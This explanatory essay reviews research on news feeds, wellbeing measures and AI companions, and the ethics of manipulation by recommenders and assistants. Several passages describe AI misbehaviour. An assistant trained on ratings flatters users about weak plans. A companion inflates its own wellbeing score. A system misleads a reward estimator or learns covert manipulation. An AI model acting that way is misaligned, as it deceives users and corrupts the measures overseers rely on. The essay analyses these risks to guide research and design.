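People choose differently when they have time to build a feed than when they scroll. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied this with young American adults in October and December 2024. Participants first had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight news posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight new posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much they wanted similar posts in their ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, but had not engaged more with high-quality sources while scrolling.

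The researchers counted someone as having a gap if they engaged with a kind of low-quality post and then gave that kind one coin or none. Of the 38 people who otherwise qualified, 34 had a gap, and the researchers excluded the other four. The threshold was generous, so this is weak evidence that the gap is almost universal. An even split would give each post 1.25 coins, so a person could show a gap by liking one partisan post and then giving a similar post one coin.

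Twenty people with a gap then had an hour-long interview. Each chose one of three invented users (a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative) and built that person's ideal feed from 15 real Facebook posts, discarding any they thought unsuitable. The researchers then showed them the same posts ranked by engagement on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled this ranking even less than randomly ordered feeds did, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Most participants preferred their own version, and one called the engagement ranking a "war zone".

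Participants talked most about balance and accuracy. Eleven of the twenty mentioned accuracy, nine wanted informative posts, seven relevant ones and five entertainment. Many also wanted to spare the invented user inflammatory or very negative posts. These aims often conflicted. One participant hesitated over a post that was accurate but likely to set the parties against each other. Another allowed some entertainment but not "throwing insults back and forth". Several ranked a post higher because the invented user's friend had liked it.

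Four people produced something close to an engagement ranking. Two reasoned as a company would and tried to keep the user on the site. The other two said they wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't know which sources to trust, so a system that relied only on their choices would not have given them one.

Kim and colleagues used invented users so that participants would feel less pressure to make themselves look good. But people may choose more worthy material for a stranger than they would want to read themselves. The study is therefore better evidence of what young adults think a feed ought to contain than of what they would be glad to find in their own.

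### When Twitter users rated their own feeds

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, who installed a browser extension. The researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person and the ten newest from accounts that person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked each person about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

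The table gives the average difference between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations. The "other side" means the reader's political opponents.

| Measure | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the other side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
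| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Users liked the ranked feed slightly more overall but liked its political tweets less. In a long-running experiment, users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer tweets per day than users with the ranked feed, according to a 2022 paper that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A company that looked only at use would have concluded that the ranking was a clear success.

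Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if the person did not want more, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's.

However, the feed became less partisan mainly by dropping tweets from the other side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side than Twitter's ranking did, but about as much towards opponents. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the two feeds. Participants in the later study by Kim and colleagues included about as many opposing views as the engagement ranking did, perhaps because they were choosing for someone else.

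The side effect counts against the hope that reflection will remove prejudice. An earlier study of Facebook by Amanda Agan and colleagues found that ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. Milli and colleagues suggest that a preference for one's own political side may be more deliberate than a preference for one's own race or religion. They also had only about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. Some people might have welcomed civil tweets from opponents if more had been available.

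These results describe Twitter shortly before it became X in July 2023. In April 2023, its ranking used ten predicted types of engagement. X has since added many more and changed their weights, so the effect sizes may be quite different now. But Epstein and colleagues still found a mismatch between X's ranking and users' stated values in autumn 2024.

Milli and colleagues also tried a small change to their third feed. When a person had rated several tweets equally, the new version ranked those less hostile to the other side first, where the original had ordered them at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more of their own side or lowering users' ratings of the tweets they were shown. However, the researchers chose the goal of reducing hostility, and users had not asked for the change.

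## The view that systems should aim at wellbeing itself

Some people think systems should aim at users' wellbeing, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person. They treat what a person wants, even after reflection, as fallible evidence of wellbeing. On this view, designers can make a feed less hostile without users asking for it, as long as there are good grounds for thinking the change makes users' lives go better.

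The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a free drug that gives no pleasure but leaves the user with a strong desire for more every morning. Going without it is very painful. If satisfying desires were what made a life good, people would have a reason to start taking the drug, because it would give them a strong desire to satisfy every day. By the same reasoning, an app that trains its users to want to check it each morning would benefit them. Giving priority to people's desires about their lives as a whole avoids this result, since most people would rather not be addicts. But John Rawls described a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Anyone who thinks she is wasting her life despite her informed preference must believe that something besides preferences makes a life good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy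 notes that people's intuitions about her differ. Its own view is closer to Aristotle's, that people want to write a great novel because they think it worth doing, rather than thinking it worth doing because they want to.

Preferences still have a use on this view. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, argue that preferences are reliable evidence of wellbeing when people are choosing for their own benefit and are reasonably good judges of it. An adult picking a film usually meets both conditions, but a lonely person deciding at one in the morning whether to send a chatbot another message may not meet the second. Sarch (2015) objected that economists still had to show that such preferences are reliable enough. Hersch (2015) added that the argument supports using other measures of wellbeing just as much as it supports using preferences. If clicks,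 mood and life satisfaction are all evidence of wellbeing but conflict, a designer needs some idea of what wellbeing is.

Besides desire theories, *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984) describes theories based on happiness and on an objective list of goods. Social scientists often use another standard, a person's satisfaction with their own life.

### Pleasant feeling

Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain, a view that goes back to ancient Greece. It is attractive because it is hard to see how something could benefit a person who never enjoys it. Jeremy Bentham, one of the best-known modern hedonists, judged an experience by how intense it was and how long it lasted.

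Experience sampling comes close to measuring what Bentham had in mind. A phone prompts people at random moments with a question such as "How are you feeling right now?", which they answer on a scale from 0 to 100. The average over a week reflects both how good the feelings were and how much of the week they filled. A related measure, the U-index, is the share of time a person spends in an unpleasant state. Someone who reports mainly unpleasant feelings at 15 of 50 prompts has a U-index of 30%. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a book-length report, the inventors of the U-index reasoned that most practical steps reduce misery rather than maximise happiness.

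A simpler option is the World Health Organization's WHO-5, a questionnaire with five statements about the past two weeks. People rate each statement from 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time), and multiplying the total by four gives a score out of 100. One statement is "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits". The others cover calm, energy, sleep and interest in daily life, so the score reflects more than pleasure.

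Experience sampling can register a change of mood within the hour, while the WHO-5 takes about two weeks to reflect one fully. A fast measure is convenient for engineers, but a system tuned to it would favour whatever cheers people up immediately. It would discourage hard exercise, which is uncomfortable at the time but may make someone happier for years. A hedonist would blame the short measurement period for this, since hedonists value pleasure next year as much as pleasure tonight. Sampling also misses people who ignore the prompts because they are busy or upset.

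If only the intensity and duration of pleasure count, a faint pleasure that lasts long enough outweighs anything. Critics imagine choosing between eighty years of rich human life and the life of a barely conscious oyster, which can last as long as one likes. On Bentham's view, the oyster's life is better if it is long enough. By the same reasoning, thousands of hours of mildly amusing clips could outweigh a few deep friendships. John Stuart Mill answered that some pleasures are of higher quality, though critics say he was then valuing something other than pleasure.

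The best-known objection to hedonism is that people care whether their experiences are real. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a device that would make people feel they were writing a great novel or making a friend while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. They could choose a lifetime of such experiences in advance, and once inside they would not know that nothing was real. Nozick thought that plugging in would be a serious mistake, because people want to do things as well as feel that they are doing them. He expected people also to refuse a machine that would turn them into whatever sort of person they wished to be, and another that would produce any result they wanted in the world. According to the *Lecture Supplement on Robert Nozick’s “The Experience Machine”*, he concluded that people want to live their lives themselves, "in contact with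 reality".

Hedonists can accept that most people would refuse to enter the experience machine and still deny that refusing is best for them. People who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it, because they cannot become absorbed in a game or a book. Those who value friendship for its own sake may therefore end up happier, and their belief that it is valuable in itself could be useful but false. The Stanford Encyclopedia presents this as the hedonist's best reply and warns against dismissing hedonism quickly because of the machine.

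### Satisfaction with one's life

Life satisfaction is a person's own judgment of their life as a whole. Plant (2020), in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, argues that a theory of wellbeing based on life satisfaction is a desire theory about one's whole life, and that only theories of this kind let individuals decide what makes their lives go well. Such a theory could appeal to a company that doesn't want to tell its users how to live.

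Pollsters often use a ladder that the psychologist Hadley Cantril published in 1965. People imagine steps numbered from 0 to 10, with the best possible life for them at the top and the worst at the bottom, and say where they stand now. On the longer Satisfaction with Life Scale, people rate five statements, such as "In most ways my life is close to my ideal", from 1 to 7.

These answers change slowly. Losing a job can lower them considerably, but a better evening hardly affects them. People also get used to many changes, so an early gain may fade. A ten-week trial of a new feed could therefore find no difference on the ladder either because the feed had no effect or because the ladder was too coarse to detect one. Answers can also change for trivial reasons. The economist Angus Deaton found that Americans placed themselves lower on the ladder if Gallup had asked them about politics first,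 and the difference was larger than the effect of the 2008 financial crisis.

The ladder also misses much of daily experience. A parent of small children may be exhausted most of the time and still choose the eighth step. People can also raise their rating by lowering their idea of the best possible life, as people with adaptive preferences do. Another objection is that babies cannot judge their lives as a whole, although their lives can plainly go well or badly.

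### Objective goods and capabilities

On an objective-list theory, some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Lists often include friendship, knowledge, achievement and autonomy. Aristotle thought that living well consists in exercising reason well, in accordance with the virtues. Some modern philosophers follow him and hold that goods belong on the list because they develop human nature. Aristotle also gave a test for whether a list is complete. If adding knowledge to a life of friendship and pleasure would improve that life, then wellbeing consists of more than friendship and pleasure.

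Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum focus on capabilities, the things people are able to do and be. Sen compared a person who is fasting with one who is starving, since both go hungry but only the person fasting could choose to eat. Sen left the choice of important capabilities to public discussion, while Nussbaum proposed ten, including bodily health, play and affiliation with others.

A designer could measure several goods at once with the PERMA-Profiler, a questionnaire based on the psychologist Martin Seligman's account of flourishing. PERMA stands for positive emotion, engagement (absorption in an activity), relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Respondents rate, for example, how far they receive help and support from others when they need it, on a scale from 0 to 10. But people can feel supported by friends who would not help in a crisis, so a designer who took objective goods seriously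 would also want facts such as how often someone sees other people. A designer concerned with capabilities would need to know about options the person didn't take, which usage logs do not record.

Some of these facts can change within a week, but a friendship or a skill takes months or years to build. These facts can also be only weakly related to how people say they are doing. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* cites a study of people near the end of life in which current illness accounted for only 20% of the variation in reported wellbeing, although researchers had expected it to be a strong proxy. An objective-list theorist could reply that health is good for people even if they don't report feeling better for it.

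Critics may call that reply elitist, because it allows something to be good for people who neither want nor enjoy it. Some philosophers avoid this objection with a hybrid theory, in which friendship or knowledge benefits people only if they also enjoy or want it. Others accept that their theory is elitist and point out that it can still be true.

### A user who talks to a companion every night

A man who has moved to a new city and knows few people there might talk to a companion app from ten until midnight every night. A researcher could measure his wellbeing just before he starts using the app and again six months later.

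| Measure | Before | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Average mood at random moments (0–100) | 48 | 58 |
| Waking time in an unpleasant state | 40% | 28% |
| WHO-5 (0–100) | 40 | 52 |
| Life-satisfaction ladder (0–10) | 5 | 5 |
| Evenings a month with other people | 6 | 2 |

A hedonist would think the user is probably better off. The comparison should be with how he would have spent the six months without the app, since he might have made friends by now and been even happier. But the hedonist has no objection to the companion itself.

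His place on the ladder hasn't changed. Perhaps the best life he can imagine includes a partner and children, and he is no nearer to having them. If he had always wanted a quiet life with someone to talk to at night, the same app, with the same effect on his mood, might have moved him up to the seventh step and so made his life better by this standard.

On most objective lists he has lost something, because he sees people less. The companion is probably not a friend in the relevant sense, since it has no troubles of its own that he could help with. Unlike someone in Nozick's machine, he isn't deceived, because he knows he is talking to software, but he still doesn't have a friend in the companion.

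For Sen and Nussbaum, much depends on why he stays in. If his acquaintances have stopped inviting him, or he now finds it a strain to be with them, he can do less than before. If they still invite him and he prefers the app tonight, his capabilities may be intact. The app might even add to the capabilities of someone who is stuck at home with an illness.

These verdicts lead to different products. A designer who cared only about mood would leave the companion unchanged, while one who cared about friendship might have it suggest calling a colleague and end the conversation at eleven. Averaging the measures would show a modest improvement and hide the differences between them.

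### Alignment myopia

The man's nightly ratings of his companion would show none of this. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) uses "alignment myopia" to mean training systems to satisfy people's immediate preferences while neglecting the longer-term consequences. The paper reviews research on four facets of wellbeing and finds a similar conflict in each.

| Facet | What users may gain now | What they may lose over time |
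|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacity | Less mental effort, faster work, help with missing skills | Critical thinking, memory, creativity, expertise |
| Social health | Company, advice, practice for difficult conversations | Social skills, patience with other people, human contact |
| Affective wellbeing | Comfort at any hour | Emotional resilience, independence from the assistant |
| Identity and agency | Confidence, a place to explore one's identity | Trust in one's own judgement, a sense of owning one's work |

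One study followed cancer specialists for a year. AI made them more productive at first, but their expertise gradually declined, and they need that expertise to notice when the AI is wrong. Ratings of individual answers would have reflected the time saved but not the loss of expertise.

The losses can also spread beyond the user. If many people turn to a chatbot after a quarrel or a bereavement, their friends lose practice at comforting others, and communities may lose some of their habits of grieving together. Denton and colleagues also worry that teams using the same assistants will converge on similar ideas.

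Some of the evidence for these risks comes from experiments, but the claims about whole societies are mostly informed speculation. Denton and colleagues do not blame training alone, and they also report lasting benefits. People who already have a moderate social network may become less lonely over the long term with a companion, and rehearsing a hard conversation can make the real one easier. The table therefore lists risks a developer should look for, and a particular user may experience none of them.

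After finding that clicks were a poor guide, many recommender companies began to optimise for "long-term value", but they usually defined it as retention or sustained use. Denton and colleagues warn developers of AI assistants against defining it the same way, because a person who depends on a product will also keep using it.

### An opt-in wellbeing mode

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that every provider of large language models offer at least one opt-in mode that it trains and tests for users' long-term wellbeing. The ordinary assistant would remain for tasks such as coding and summarising, where people can judge an answer at once. The wellbeing mode would be for relationships, hard decisions and personal goals, where the answer people want to hear may not help them.

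An assistant now succeeds if the user likes its reply. In the wellbeing mode, the provider would measure success days or weeks later, by asking whether the user regrets a decision, sees the situation more clearly or has made progress towards a goal. Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking about a love interest's ambiguous messages. Answering "They're probably just busy" once is harmless, but after weeks of such answers the person may still be avoiding an honest look at the situation.

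The provider also has to decide whose interests count. If a woman asks an assistant for help with an angry message to her sister, training on the woman's satisfaction alone ignores the sister's interests. Anderson and colleagues would add limits on harm to other people and on damage to the public's shared understanding of facts. They would also check whether the assistant agrees more readily with some groups of users than with others.

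Last, the user would choose the assistant's role. A "concierge" does what the user asks, a "collaborator" thinks the problem through with them, and a "coach" challenges them. Whenever the assistant disagrees, it should briefly explain why, citing the evidence or the user's stated goals, and the user can overrule it. In the mode, the system would also look for patterns across many conversations, such as repeated requests for reassurance, lost sleep or reliance on the assistant for everyday decisions. It might then slow the conversation down, mention the pattern and ask whether the user wants a different role. It might go on to suggest outside help in more serious cases. As a coach, the lonely man's companion might point out that he has cancelled plans twice this month, though he had said he wanted to meet people.

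Some people would add these features by changing only the app's design, which is quicker and easier to reverse than retraining the model. Anderson and colleagues reply that a model trained for immediate approval will keep undermining such features. This is plausible, but they have not tested it by training a model for the new mode and comparing the two approaches.

They also avoid committing to one theory of wellbeing. For follow-up studies they recommend both the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA-Profiler, which could easily give different results for the lonely man. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm, but they don't choose a theory either. They expect different goods to reinforce each other, as when good character helps someone achieve a goal and the achievement brings satisfaction and happiness.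 These goods often will, but when they don't, what the assistant encourages will depend on how the provider weights the measures.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* is more cautious. It holds that assistants should not harm their users' wellbeing and leaves open whether they should aim to improve it. This standard would rule out flattery that harms people, but a provider would still have to decide whether four fewer evenings with other people count as harm.

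### Rewarding outcomes that appear weeks later

An engineer who wanted to train a system on wellbeing would face the credit-assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which of many actions caused a later result. The lonely man's companion might send him 1,200 messages in a month, after which he fills in one WHO-5 questionnaire. If his score has risen by eight points, the engineer cannot tell whether a joke on the third night helped, or a question on the twentieth, or whether the improvement came from something else, such as a pay rise.

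Comparing large groups helps with this, but only up to a point. Suppose a new version of the companion raises scores by 2 points on average, and that individual scores vary with a standard deviation of 20. The number of people needed in each group, by the usual statistical standards, is about

*n* = 15.7 × (standard deviation / effect)²

or 1,570. A large company could manage that for a few versions a year. But if the 2-point gain came equally from 1,200 messages, detecting the effect of one of them would take more than two billion people in each group. Training needs feedback on individual messages or at least on conversations, so engineers tend to use signals that are plentiful, such as ratings and return visits.

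Of the three other signals that Anderson and colleagues suggest, the easiest to collect are features of a single reply that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as whether it invites the user to consider another person's perspective or comforts them without endorsing everything they say. Another AI model could score these features immediately, but researchers would first have to confirm that they predict later outcomes. The hardest signal to collect comes from comparing whole series of conversations, so that training can favour those that ended with less regret.

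Between these is a model that estimates the eventual outcome from the conversation so far. Suppose it predicts the WHO-5 score that a user will give in four weeks. Its estimate is 50 at the start and then 52, 47 and 55 after three replies, and the user's actual score is 60. The engineer can reward each reply with the change in the estimate, and add a final correction when the real score arrives:

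(52 − 50) + (47 − 52) + (55 − 47) + (60 − 55) = 60 − 50 = 10

The second reply gets a penalty of 5 immediately instead of a month later. The intermediate estimates cancel out, so the total depends only on the real score and on a starting estimate that the assistant could not influence. This technique, called potential-based shaping, therefore speeds up learning without changing which behaviour is best. But it depends on collecting the real score. If most users never answer the follow-up, an assistant can earn reward by saying things that mislead the estimator. The technique also doesn't show that the WHO-5 was the right target, as Anderson and colleagues point out.

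Medical researchers and economists use the word "surrogate" for an early result that stands in for a later one. Suppose past records show that users score 2 points higher after two months for each extra day they saw a friend in the first week. If a new version of the companion raises the number of days with friends by half a day, the engineer can forecast, after one week, a gain of one point at two months. The forecast is reliable only if seeing friends causes the improvement, and it may be that happier people simply go out more. The forecast also fails if the new version affects wellbeing in some other way, for example by keeping people up late, because the surrogate doesn't measure lost sleep.

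Recommender engineers already work with surrogates. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes earlier methods that treat short-term results as perfect stand-ins for customer retention, and proposes one that treats them as imperfect early signs. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* reports that Pinterest, a site for saving images and ideas, combines signs of deeper use with penalties for behaviour that predicts a poor long-term outcome. Pinterest also rewards recommendations that lead people to interests they had not explored. The method could in principle serve wellbeing, but Pinterest's long-term target is retention. A company can check a retention surrogate against its own logs, but to check a wellbeing surrogate it has to survey people months later.

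### Paternalism

Many people would object to a company deciding what is good for them. An AI companion that ends conversations at 11 p.m., for example, treats adults as unable to choose their own bedtime. Heavy-handed guidance can also provoke people into doing the opposite of what it recommends.

One reply is that a theory of wellbeing doesn't by itself justify interfering with anyone. A person can believe that friendship is good for everyone and also that no one should push others into it. Autonomy may itself be on the list of goods, in which case overriding someone's choice does them some harm even if the result is good.

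Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help them act on their own higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals. Under consented guidance, users rely on the system much as a patient relies on a doctor's knowledge but makes the final decision. Anderson and colleagues rely on the same idea when they make the mode optional and let users overrule it. They concede that some paternalism remains, because default settings and the names of the modes still influence people, and they want outsiders to audit those choices.

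Consent is harder to interpret when a person's wishes change during the day, as they did for the woman who overrode her screen-time limit every night. Suppose the lonely man chooses the coach in the morning and wants the concierge back at 11:30 that night. If he can switch at once, he will be without the coach on the nights when he most needs it. If he has to wait until morning, the company is enforcing his earlier choice against his later one. Letting him decide in advance how long a switch should take is the least paternalistic way to make the mode effective, but it still lets his morning choice override his evening one. The people who most need the mode may also never turn it on.

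### Cultural bias

A wellbeing scale may fit some people better than others. The WHO-5 includes a statement about cheerfulness, which suits people who think a good life is a cheerful one better than people who value duty or calm. People also use scales differently. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* notes that people in different groups can give different answers when their lives are equally good, or similar answers when their experiences differ. An assistant trained on such scores worldwide might push everyone towards the ideals of the people who wrote the questions.

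Nussbaum answered a similar charge by keeping her list general and letting each society work out the details. Because she asks what people are able to do, someone who fasts for religious reasons or chooses a solitary life does not count as badly off. Designers can also ask the people concerned. In *Translating the value of well-being into design features of social media platforms*, Figueroa, Marin and colleagues (2026) started from a review that found 24 conceptions of mental wellbeing. They interviewed six experts and held a focus group with young users of Dime, a small social network advertised as good for wellbeing. They asked about concrete expectations, because people seldom talk in terms such as "autonomy", and turned the answers into requirements for designers. A single focus group cannot establish what young people in general want, but a platform could repeat the procedure with many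 groups.

There is some evidence that local measures work better. During the COVID-19 pandemic, students and staff at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands helped build a survey of their own wellbeing, which had 20,311 participants over two years. In an experiment with 1,719 of them, reported in *Designing Positive AI* (van der Maden, 2024), the local survey did better than both an internationally validated questionnaire and one designed for their kind of setting. But Delft is one university, and a survey written for it cannot show whether its students are doing better than students in Lagos. Van der Maden recommends combining general theories with local knowledge, which for a global platform would mean maintaining many surveys.

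### Gaming the measure

By Goodhart's law, a wellbeing score would become less reliable once companies trained systems to raise it. An AI companion could raise its user's score by improving his life, or by telling him every night how well he is doing until he answers the wellbeing questions more generously. This could happen without any intent to inflate the score, because training would reinforce whatever behavior preceded higher scores.

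A company could also improve its users' average wellbeing score by losing unhappy users. Suppose half of its 100 users score 40 and half score 60, for an average of 50. If 25 of the users who score 40 leave, the average rises to 53.3 although nobody feels better. Following up with everyone who started, including those who left, would prevent this, but many would not reply.

Because people adapt, a measure can be misleading even if no one is trying to cheat. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* describes a study that compared a search system with versions deliberately made worse. Users of the worse versions succeeded just as often, because they changed how they searched. Similarly, someone who gets used to an AI companion may stop expecting much from human company and report being content.

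The report recommends starting with a varied set of proxies, revising them with users' help and monitoring what happens after release. A company could also keep one measure out of training and see whether it improves along with the others. If WHO-5 scores rise while users see their friends less, the company has reason to investigate. Both measures could still be wrong in the same direction, particularly if both depend on users' self-reports.

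Anderson and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, since companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which can affect people's lives for years without anyone checking. They accept that follow-up surveys collect intimate information and want them to be voluntary and to ask for as little as possible. These limits protect users but leave the company with fewer answers from a less representative group. They would therefore use the surveys for evaluation first, and train on them only after researchers have validated them. Using a survey to choose between a few versions a year puts far less optimisation pressure on it than training a model to raise the score with every reply.

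## The view that systems should protect users' own judgement

A companion app could get a lonely man to go out to dinner with a colleague in several ways. It could remind him that he wanted to see more people, tell him how hurt the colleague would be if he cancelled, or give duller replies after six o'clock until he got bored and left. If he enjoyed the dinner equally in each case, a wellbeing survey would hardly distinguish them. Some people think that how a recommender or assistant influences its users matters more than how they end up as a result. They think users should be able to notice an influence, think about it and decide for themselves.

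This view lets a designer avoid choosing a theory of the good life, but it needs an account of which influences are wrong. Most of the debate is about manipulation.

### Manipulation as hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentional, hidden influence on people's decisions that targets and exploits their weaknesses as decision-makers. An influence is hidden if people are unaware of it and could not easily discover it by asking themselves why they acted. Persuasion offers reasons to consider, and coercion leaves only one acceptable option, but in both cases people usually know what is happening. Someone can manipulate people by lying to them, or by playing on their fears without telling them anything false.

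Online services are well suited to this because they hold records that reveal people's weaknesses, they adjust what each person sees from moment to moment, and users soon stop noticing the interface. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported, citing internal documents, that Facebook could detect when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements at them.

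Susser and colleagues argue that the basic harm of manipulation is to autonomy, people's capacity to make their own decisions for reasons they would endorse on reflection. A well-meaning manipulator might get someone to eat better and exercise, but they would no longer understand their own behaviour. Someone whose lifelong bad habit vanished overnight would be glad, but probably also suspicious. Susser and colleagues accept that a large enough benefit, such as saving a life, can justify the harm.

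Their definition fits open manipulation poorly. Guilt trips and nagging are hard to miss, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out, yet people commonly call them manipulative. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, describes an expert in online marketing who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why they appear and tries to ignore them, but she starts to doubt her plan not to have children. Klenk adds that if manipulation had to stay hidden, it would stop being manipulation whenever the target saw through it. Whether an advertiser had manipulated someone would then depend on how alert that person was, and educating the public would seem to solve the problem completely.

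Klenk proposes that people manipulate someone when they try to make that person do, think or feel something without caring whether their method reveals a reason to do so. He first called this careless influence, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he prefers "indifference" because a manipulator may plan carefully. The definition even covers parents who use whatever works to get a small child into a coat, and Klenk suspects that such manipulation is often permissible.

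### Manipulation that nobody planned

These definitions fit a person who is trying to influence someone. A recommender or an assistant might instead acquire manipulative behaviour in training, without anyone at the company intending it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe four features that a definition for such systems could use:

- **Incentive:** changing the user's behaviour, beliefs, preferences or mood would raise the system's reward in training.
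- **Intent:** the system's behaviour fits a process of planning how the influence will serve some objective.
- **Covertness:** the user is unaware of how the system is trying to influence them.
- **Harm:** the user would have been better off without the influence.

Each is difficult to establish. A system with an incentive may never act on it, because it had too little data or training to learn how. One test for intent is whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects on people, but outsiders can seldom run that test on a commercial product. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests inferring intent from the aims of the designers or the product, or relying on whether the company could have foreseen the harm, as negligence law does.

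Researchers could measure covertness by asking users whether they knew what a system was doing, but users may misunderstand the system, and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. Researchers cannot measure harm by comparing users with their earlier selves, because people change anyway and a news feed is supposed to change what its readers believe. They could instead compare users with how they would have been without the recommender, but they would have to decide what would have replaced it, which could be a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no app at all.

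Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert, because people who know about an influence are persuaded if they meaningfully agree to it and coerced if they do not. But Klenk's marketing expert was neither persuaded nor coerced, since she never agreed to the advertisements and nobody took away any of her options. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) takes a safer position, treating covertness as a sign of manipulation while warning that emotional pressure can be manipulative without being covert.

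### A feed, an assistant and a tutor

Three cases show how much these features can determine. A feed detects that a user lingers on diet videos and shows more of them. An assistant trained on users' ratings praises a weak business plan. A tutoring program chooses exercises so that a pupil comes to like mathematics.

| Feature | Diet videos | Flattery | Mathematics tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | To hold attention, and to deepen the user's worry if later sessions count | To earn a high rating | To change the pupil, by design |
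| Intent | Doubtful if the model only predicts the next reaction | Possible but hard to establish | Clear in the designers, possible in the system |
| Covertness | High, since many users don't know that a pause counts | The praise is visible but the reason for it is not | Low if the pupil asked for help and knows how it works |
| Harm | Serious for someone with an eating disorder | Likely if the user acts on the praise | Usually none |

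An ordinary ranking model estimates how long the user will watch, so the feed can do harm without anything like a plan. Susser and colleagues' definition clearly applies only if the company knows that the feed exploits worries about weight and leaves it running. Klenk's applies even without that knowledge, because the company wants people to keep watching and its ranking doesn't depend on whether the videos give them any reason to.

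The danger of manipulation grows if a company optimises for use over months. A long series of recommendations might make someone addicted, even though no single one can. Platforms have considered long-term objectives partly as a remedy for clickbait, which Carroll and colleagues find ironic because such objectives create openings for slower manipulation that is harder to detect.

This view also affects how the company may respond to the problem. If it inferred that the user had an eating disorder and silently removed the videos, it would be acting on a guess about their health that they could not see or correct. Stray and colleagues note that privacy is a reason not to infer that someone has a disease, even when early help would be useful. Asking whether the user wants fewer diet videos would respect their judgement more, although a person who is ill may say no.

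A user whose assistant flatters them about a plan can see the praise but takes it for an honest opinion. Philosophers who define manipulation as trickery would object that the praise leaves the user with a false belief about the plan. On Klenk's definition, the problem is that the developer trained the assistant to win approval without caring whether the plan deserved the praise.

The tutor has the clearest incentive to change someone, yet it is the least troubling of the three. Some researchers would count all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues reply that a tutor that didn't change its pupils would be useless, and that people can consent to being influenced, for example by asking a recommender to get them to learn more mathematics.

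The tutor's method still matters. A well-chosen problem lets the pupil see why mathematics is interesting, whereas badges for daily practice may only keep the pupil at the screen. Susser and colleagues give a similar example from work, in which Uber reminds drivers of their progress towards an earnings goal when they try to close the app. Incentive and intent help to identify systems that need watching, but a tutor and a manipulator can have the same incentive and intent. They differ mostly in whether the person agreed to the influence and whether it gives them reasons.

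### Nudges and neutral design

A nudge is a deliberate change to how options are presented that steers people without removing options or changing what they cost. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made the idea famous with examples such as default settings that encourage saving for retirement and cafeterias that put healthier food at eye level.

Sunstein (2015) argues in *The Ethics of Nudging* that objecting to nudging in general is pointless, because people always choose in some setting and every setting influences them. Feeds are a good example, since some post has to come first and even a chronological feed favours people who post often. In *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction* (2015), Sunstein adds that nudged people keep their agency because they can still choose otherwise.

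The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers the argument from inevitability with two examples. A passenger in a crowded subway car, on his way to a job interview, cannot avoid bumping into people, but that does not entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door as it closes. Similarly, a surgeon has to describe an operation somehow, but choosing to say that 90% of patients survive, because the patient would refuse on hearing that 10% die, may still be manipulative. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron, writing in The New York Review of Books, accepted that choices always have some structure and described nudging as the self-conscious design of that structure.

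Nobody can build a neutral feed, but designers can still choose between helping people think and exploiting the fact that they often don't. Susser and colleagues don't consider nutrition labels manipulative, because they inform people openly, but think placing food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is, because it influences customers without their noticing. Sunstein may largely agree. He thinks it is very hard to object to a fully transparent nudge that has a legitimate aim and is subject to public scrutiny, but he accepts that manipulative nudges can be objectionable, especially when people have not consented.

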